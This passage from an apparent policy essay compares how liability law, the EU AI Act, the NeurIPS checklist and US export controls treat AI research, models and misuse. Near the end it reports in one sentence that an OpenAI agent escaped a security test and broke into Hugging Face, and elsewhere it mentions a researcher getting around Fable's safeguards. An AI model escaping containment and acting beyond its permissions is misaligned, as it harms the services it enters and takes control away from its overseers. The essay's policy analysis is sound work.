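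A simpler model than Gans's shows why compensation can help attackers. Suppose an attacker and a defender pay the same price for effort, and the attacker's chance of success equals his share of the total. In equilibrium, each side's effort is proportional to what it has at stake. If a hacker stands to gain $1 million and a bank to lose $3 million, the attack succeeds one time in four, whatever the AI costs. If the developer must refund $2 million of the bank's loss, the bank has only $1 million at stake and the attack succeeds half the time.

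| | Bank bears the whole loss | Developer refunds $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker's possible gain | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bank's own possible loss | $3 million | $1 million |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 25% | 50% |
| Hacker's expected profit | $62,500 | $250,000 |

Gans finds that a company with no competitors should sometimes be liable for part of the damage but never all of it, provided its service is worth having and everyone's access to it for cybersecurity stays the same. The conclusion changes when companies can add safeguards that don't affect productive uses. With strong competition, society does best if every company adds them, but each has an incentive to remove its own unless liability is high enough. The lawyers suing Stability AI allege a similar incentive. Gans finds that liability would be redundant if the law required the safeguards.

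The worry that compensation makes victims careless applies better to banks than to people. A bank can spend more on security, but a woman whose photograph is already online can do little to protect herself, and the pupils at Tumbler Ridge could do little either. Paying them would not make them careless. Gans's model therefore gives a reason to limit liability for hacking that does not apply to fake sexual pictures.

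### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The new directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A victim need not prove negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove, a court may presume one when the evidence makes it likely.

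A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. This rule removes much of the superseding-cause defence, but only after the victim has shown a defect. A developer could still argue that its model was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and that the criminal caused the harm.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Its explanatory recitals also exclude information and bare source code. Together these provisions treat the layers of an AI system differently.

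| What someone supplies | Whether the directive covers it |
|---|---|
| A paper describing a method | No, because information is not a product |
| An open-source model from a university with no commercial aim | No |
| A commercial app built on that university's model | Yes, but the app's maker is liable and the university is not |
| An open-weight model that a company releases as part of its business | Probably |
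| A hosted service | Yes |

The fourth row is uncertain because a company may charge nothing for its model. The recitals count software as commercial if people provide money or, in most cases, personal data in exchange for it, and a downloaded model may require neither. But the open-source exemption covers only software that people may freely use, change and share. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, so a court might decide that a model under such a licence is not open-source.

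The university's exemption depends on its lack of a commercial aim, not on how dangerous its model is, so a university and a commercial developer could face different liability for identical models.

Even where the directive applies, it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A woman humiliated by a fake picture has no claim under it unless she suffers a recognised psychological injury, and a bank customer cannot use it to recover savings stolen by a hacker. Both would have to rely on national law, where they would usually need to prove fault.

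## Rules that exempt research from responsibility for its use

The European directive does not cover papers because information is not a product. Other rules exempt work because it is research, so they have to define where research ends. The organisers of a machine learning conference, EU lawmakers and American export officials each set that limit in a different place.

### The NeurIPS checklist

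*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) reports that in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, first required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work. A year later the organisers made the statement optional, narrowed it to negative effects, and added a checklist and an ethics review.

Authors attach the completed checklist to their papers, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did with *ABHBench*, a study of how AI models make moral decisions. According to the checklist's guidance, many papers will probably be foundational research with no particular application, but authors should point out any "direct path" to a harmful one. For example, it is legitimate to mention that people could use higher-quality generative models to make deepfakes for disinformation, but authors need not mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks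 could help people train deepfake models faster.

The examples make more sense as a rule about how much of a technique's use is harmful than as a rule about purpose or distance from harm. Neither team wants to make deepfakes, and the two papers differ only slightly in distance, because somebody may still have to train a model with either technique. A faster training algorithm helps people who forecast the weather as much as people who fake photographs, so readers would learn nothing from a warning on every such paper. Better image generation has fewer kinds of use, and deception is a noticeable part of them.

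That is a sensible rule for warnings, but a small harmful share can still be a large amount of harm. Suppose models trained with a new algorithm produce 10 billion outputs, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and people use a technique for lifelike faces to make 10 million pictures, one in 100 of them harmful. The algorithm then contributes to a million harmful outputs and the face technique to 100,000, though some of these might have existed anyway. If 2% of the algorithm's harmful outputs depended on it, and half of the harmful pictures depended on the face technique, the totals are 20,000 and 50,000, and the checklist has picked out the more harmful paper. If 10% of the algorithm's harmful outputs depended on it, its total is 100,000, and the checklist has picked out the less harmful paper.

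The exemption for generic algorithms can also go out of date. Low-rank adaptation became a quick way to copy real people's likenesses only after its inventors had published it. Researchers who publish a similar method in 2026 could still call it generic, but the path to harm is now direct. The "direct path" test handles this better than the example does, if authors apply it to the world as it is when they publish. The test also covers the imagined mathematician who finds a fast way to factor large numbers, even though that work is as foundational as research can be.

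The wording used to be stricter. NeurIPS (2022) told authors that being foundational "does not imply that research has no societal impacts", and that they should mention a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work". Neither phrase appears in the checklist that Li and colleagues completed. Without them, researchers who develop a generic method can more easily answer that the question does not apply.

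Under a separate item, authors who release a trained model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as usage rules or safety filters. The item's examples of such models include pre-trained language models and image generators. The organisers do not ask here whether the work was foundational. In effect, they distinguish more firmly between papers and models than between kinds of paper.

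Crossing either line has few consequences, because the checklist mostly calls for disclosure. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) emphasize transparency because reviewers cannot always draw "a bright line" between ethical and unethical work. Similarly, under the journal TMLR's guidelines, researchers can no longer simply assume their work will do more good than harm, but they are asked to avoid "excessive speculation", and editors may reject a paper in rare cases. A company that keeps its methods secret does not have to answer any of these questions.

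### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The purpose exclusion fits general-purpose models badly. A university group may train an image model only to study it, but once the files are released, other people can use the model for other purposes. The group may still escape the Act, because a model is placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A company that releases an identical model for free is usually covered, since free supply still counts if it is part of a business. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "research preview" would therefore not have exempted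 it.

After release, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends, while the work still looks like research.

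These duties are only partly about misuse. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the accompanying code of practice calls for extensive precautions but is voluntary. They add that the Act tacitly relies on the assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for agents that adapt as they work.

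Someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The modifier is then responsible only for the modification. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing went into the original, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

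A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model to draw one particular woman uses far less compute than the threshold of a third of 10²³ operations. A good home computer might perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 15 minutes of fine-tuning uses about 10¹⁷. Reaching the threshold would take that computer more than ten years. Removing a model's refusals also takes little compute. The threshold therefore misses the modifications that do most to bring a model closer to harm, and covers compute-heavy ones that may be harmless, such as teaching a model several new languages.

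Wang and colleagues, who oppose rules aimed at the model itself, argue that such rules have to rely on technical features like computing power, which are easy to define and measure but poor proxies for harm. The best defence of the computing threshold is that a lower one would make thousands of students and small firms write documentation for models they did not train. A law against making sexual pictures of people without their consent deals with the hobbyist more directly, but it applies to him only after he, or somebody using his files, has made one.

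### Export controls and published research

American export controls restrict information as well as goods. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Without an exemption, a professor might need a licence to teach a foreign graduate student.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excludes *fundamental research* from its export controls. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that the researchers intend to publish are exempt, but they become subject to the controls again if a university or company decides to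 keep them proprietary. The exclusion doesn't depend on the researchers' purpose or on how close the work is to a harmful use.

A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further circulation, and posting it on a public website is enough. An open-weight model can qualify even if it is a finished product. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), partly because, officials warned, AI could help non-experts to design chemical and biological weapons. But WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the requirement exempted published weights and models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a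 critical essay, quotes the official reason for exempting published weights, that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the whole rule in May 2025.

BIS still controls technology for producing a firearm, even after somebody posts it online, if the file is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A metallurgy paper or a gunsmithing textbook stays exempt. BIS has removed the exemption for published information where almost no applied step is left. The exception resembles patent law's treatment of a part that fits only one invention, because a gun file makes only a gun. A downloaded AI model is just as ready to use, but most of what people do with it is harmless.

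### The June 2026 order

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company complained that the order did not specify the security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was fair and "grounded in technical facts".

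The order followed a report from an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could help make a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic said it revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let selected American firms and agencies use Mythos again, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees back. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

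The research exemption did not protect Anthropic, because the company keeps its weights secret. Whether the department had the power to act is a separate question. It imposed the licence requirement through a letter to one company, which avoids the usual public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a hosted model "releases" any technology, since the user never sees the weights or the code. BIS has explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The government could answer that rivals can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner that version is not a deemed export. It also mentions the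 exclusion for published software as a possible defence for Anthropic, but the company had opened access to Fable without publishing its files.

Under the text of that exclusion, Anthropic could have put Fable beyond export control by posting its weights for anyone to copy. The Amazon researcher's discovery would then have mattered more, since nobody could have repaired the copies. Because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could add a new classifier and bring the model back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, finds it ironic that open-weight models have escaped control because nobody can contain them once they are public. The control falls on the developer that can still act against misuse. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that any business could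 download it and run it anywhere.

The table compares how the three sets of rules treat each layer.

| What someone produces | NeurIPS checklist | EU AI Act | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a generic training method | No need to mention deepfakes | Outside the Act | Exempt once published |
| Paper on better image generation | Should point out a direct path to harm | Outside the Act | Exempt once published |
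| Model kept in the laboratory | No safeguards needed, as nothing is released | Mostly exempt until release | Not exempt if proprietary, though no rule now lists model weights |
| Open-weight model | Safeguards expected if misuse is likely | Covered if commercial, with lighter duties for most open-source models | Exempt once published |
| Hosted model | Applies only if there is a paper about it | Covered | Disputed since the June 2026 order |

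None of the three rules has much effect on the method paper. They differ most in how they treat the open-weight model, which is also the case where the developer gives up the most control.

### What military grant calls show

A rule that exempts published research applies regardless of who paid for the research or why. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, by David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman, examines how the US Defense Department describes the research it wants. They started with 46,175 calls for grant proposals from a government website and kept only the PDF files among the 9,292 from the Defense Department, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. To choose documents to read closely, they built a search tool, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes that recur each year, and used software to sort the text into 40 topics. They chose documents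 that included three recurring programmes labelled as basic research.

Several "basic research" funding calls included uses in battle. One was for work on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", which would link equipment and soldiers in combat, and it offered a route to further money for applied research. In 2016, the neuroscience part of another programme included connecting brains to machines to help soldiers recover from brain injuries. Later calls aimed to connect soldiers to AI systems. A neuroscientist could have worked on much the same problem throughout and called it basic, while the funder's purpose moved from medicine to fighting.

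The study does not count the basic research calls that mention battlefield uses, so it cannot show how common they are, and it presents its reading as indicative. It examines the calls but not the grants that followed, so it cannot show whether any funded project helped to build a weapon. It also does not try to establish what officials or researchers intended. A call may mention the battlefield to satisfy the department's budget officers, and the winning proposal may have nothing to do with it.

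The study does show that anyone who applied to the Internet of Battlefield Things programme had been told what it was for, and so cannot say later that military use was unforeseeable. It is much weaker evidence about what a mathematician with a broad grant could have foreseen, and no evidence about researchers without military money. For those who did apply, it also shows that the legal exemption has little to do with moral responsibility. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, and its policy is that researchers should normally be free to publish the results. That freedom makes the work "fundamental research" under the export rules, whatever the money was for.

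### What surveillance patents show

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced computer vision research from publication to use. Computer vision is the field that teaches computers to interpret images. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

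The number of papers that fed into surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to a summary by Nature Asia. In a random sample of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, their movements or the places where they live and work. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

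Extracting data about people can serve purposes other than spying. A car has to detect pedestrians to brake for them, and a hospital system has to detect patients to notice when one falls. A patent can also claim an invention that nobody has built. Lawyers and patent examiners cite papers for many reasons, so a citation does not prove that the inventors needed the paper. The fivefold rise does not show that the field turned towards surveillance either, because the share of papers linked to surveillance would be unchanged if the conference published five times as many papers in the 2010s.

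The study gives computer vision researchers general foresight, meaning good reason to expect that somebody will use work like theirs to watch people. It does not show that any particular paper made a surveillance system possible, or that its author could have prevented one.

It does expose a weakness in the NeurIPS checklist, which relies on authors to describe their own work. Researchers often call the people in their images "objects" and their work "object detection", which sounds as generic as an optimisation algorithm. Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, says in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. An author who thinks the method finds objects may see no direct path to surveillance, although most of the objects are people.

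### Reasons to keep the exemptions

Lawmakers can keep a clear exemption for research even if the moral line behind it is blurred, because someone exempt from a rule can still be to blame. The strongest reason to keep it is to protect open inquiry. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, 20 of which could do serious harm. If official reviewers caught 16 of those but wrongly held back 5% of the rest, they would delay about 1,000 harmless papers to stop 16 dangerous ones. Other researchers would go without those results, and some authors would avoid the subject altogether.

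Officials might also misuse the power to decide which research is dangerous. The order against Anthropic came during a wider quarrel between the company and the government, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless" letter based on disputed facts, and reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A university laboratory would be much less able than Anthropic to fight such a letter. Exempting published research protects at least that work.

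Safety research needs leeway too, because it often involves deliberately doing what a rule against misuse would forbid. People have to attack a model to find out whether its safeguards work, and rules ought to encourage what the Amazon researcher did. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem. The AI Act's exclusion for work before release lets developers test dangerous abilities without first meeting the rules for finished products. NeurIPS suggests that authors publish defences along with attacks.

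But a paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard can be misused very directly, whatever it is called. The exclusion for work before release also assumes that harm starts with release, which is no longer always true. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a security test. The Act partly deals with this by not extending the exclusion to tests in real-world conditions, but an agent can turn a closed test into a real-world one without anyone planning it.

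The remaining argument for these exemptions is practical. An official can check in minutes whether somebody published a file, and can usually estimate how much computing a model took to train. Finding out what a researcher foresaw, or how much a paper contributed to a stranger's crime, could take years. Rules that depended on those questions would deter cautious people with small budgets more than reckless people with large ones. The argument is strong for a method paper, because little is lost by exempting it when other people must still train and release a model.

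The case for the exemption is weaker for open-weight models, where the same easy test exempts a finished product. Regulators could narrow the exemption for these models without asking about anyone's state of mind, as BIS did with gun files. For example, a rule could withdraw it from files tuned to draw one real person without that person's consent. An official could check this by running the file and asking the person whether they consented. The rule would cover the hobbyist and the website that hosts his work, which the one-third threshold misses, but not his method or the general model he started from. It also would not cover a general model that produces the same picture from a single photograph and a one-sentence prompt.
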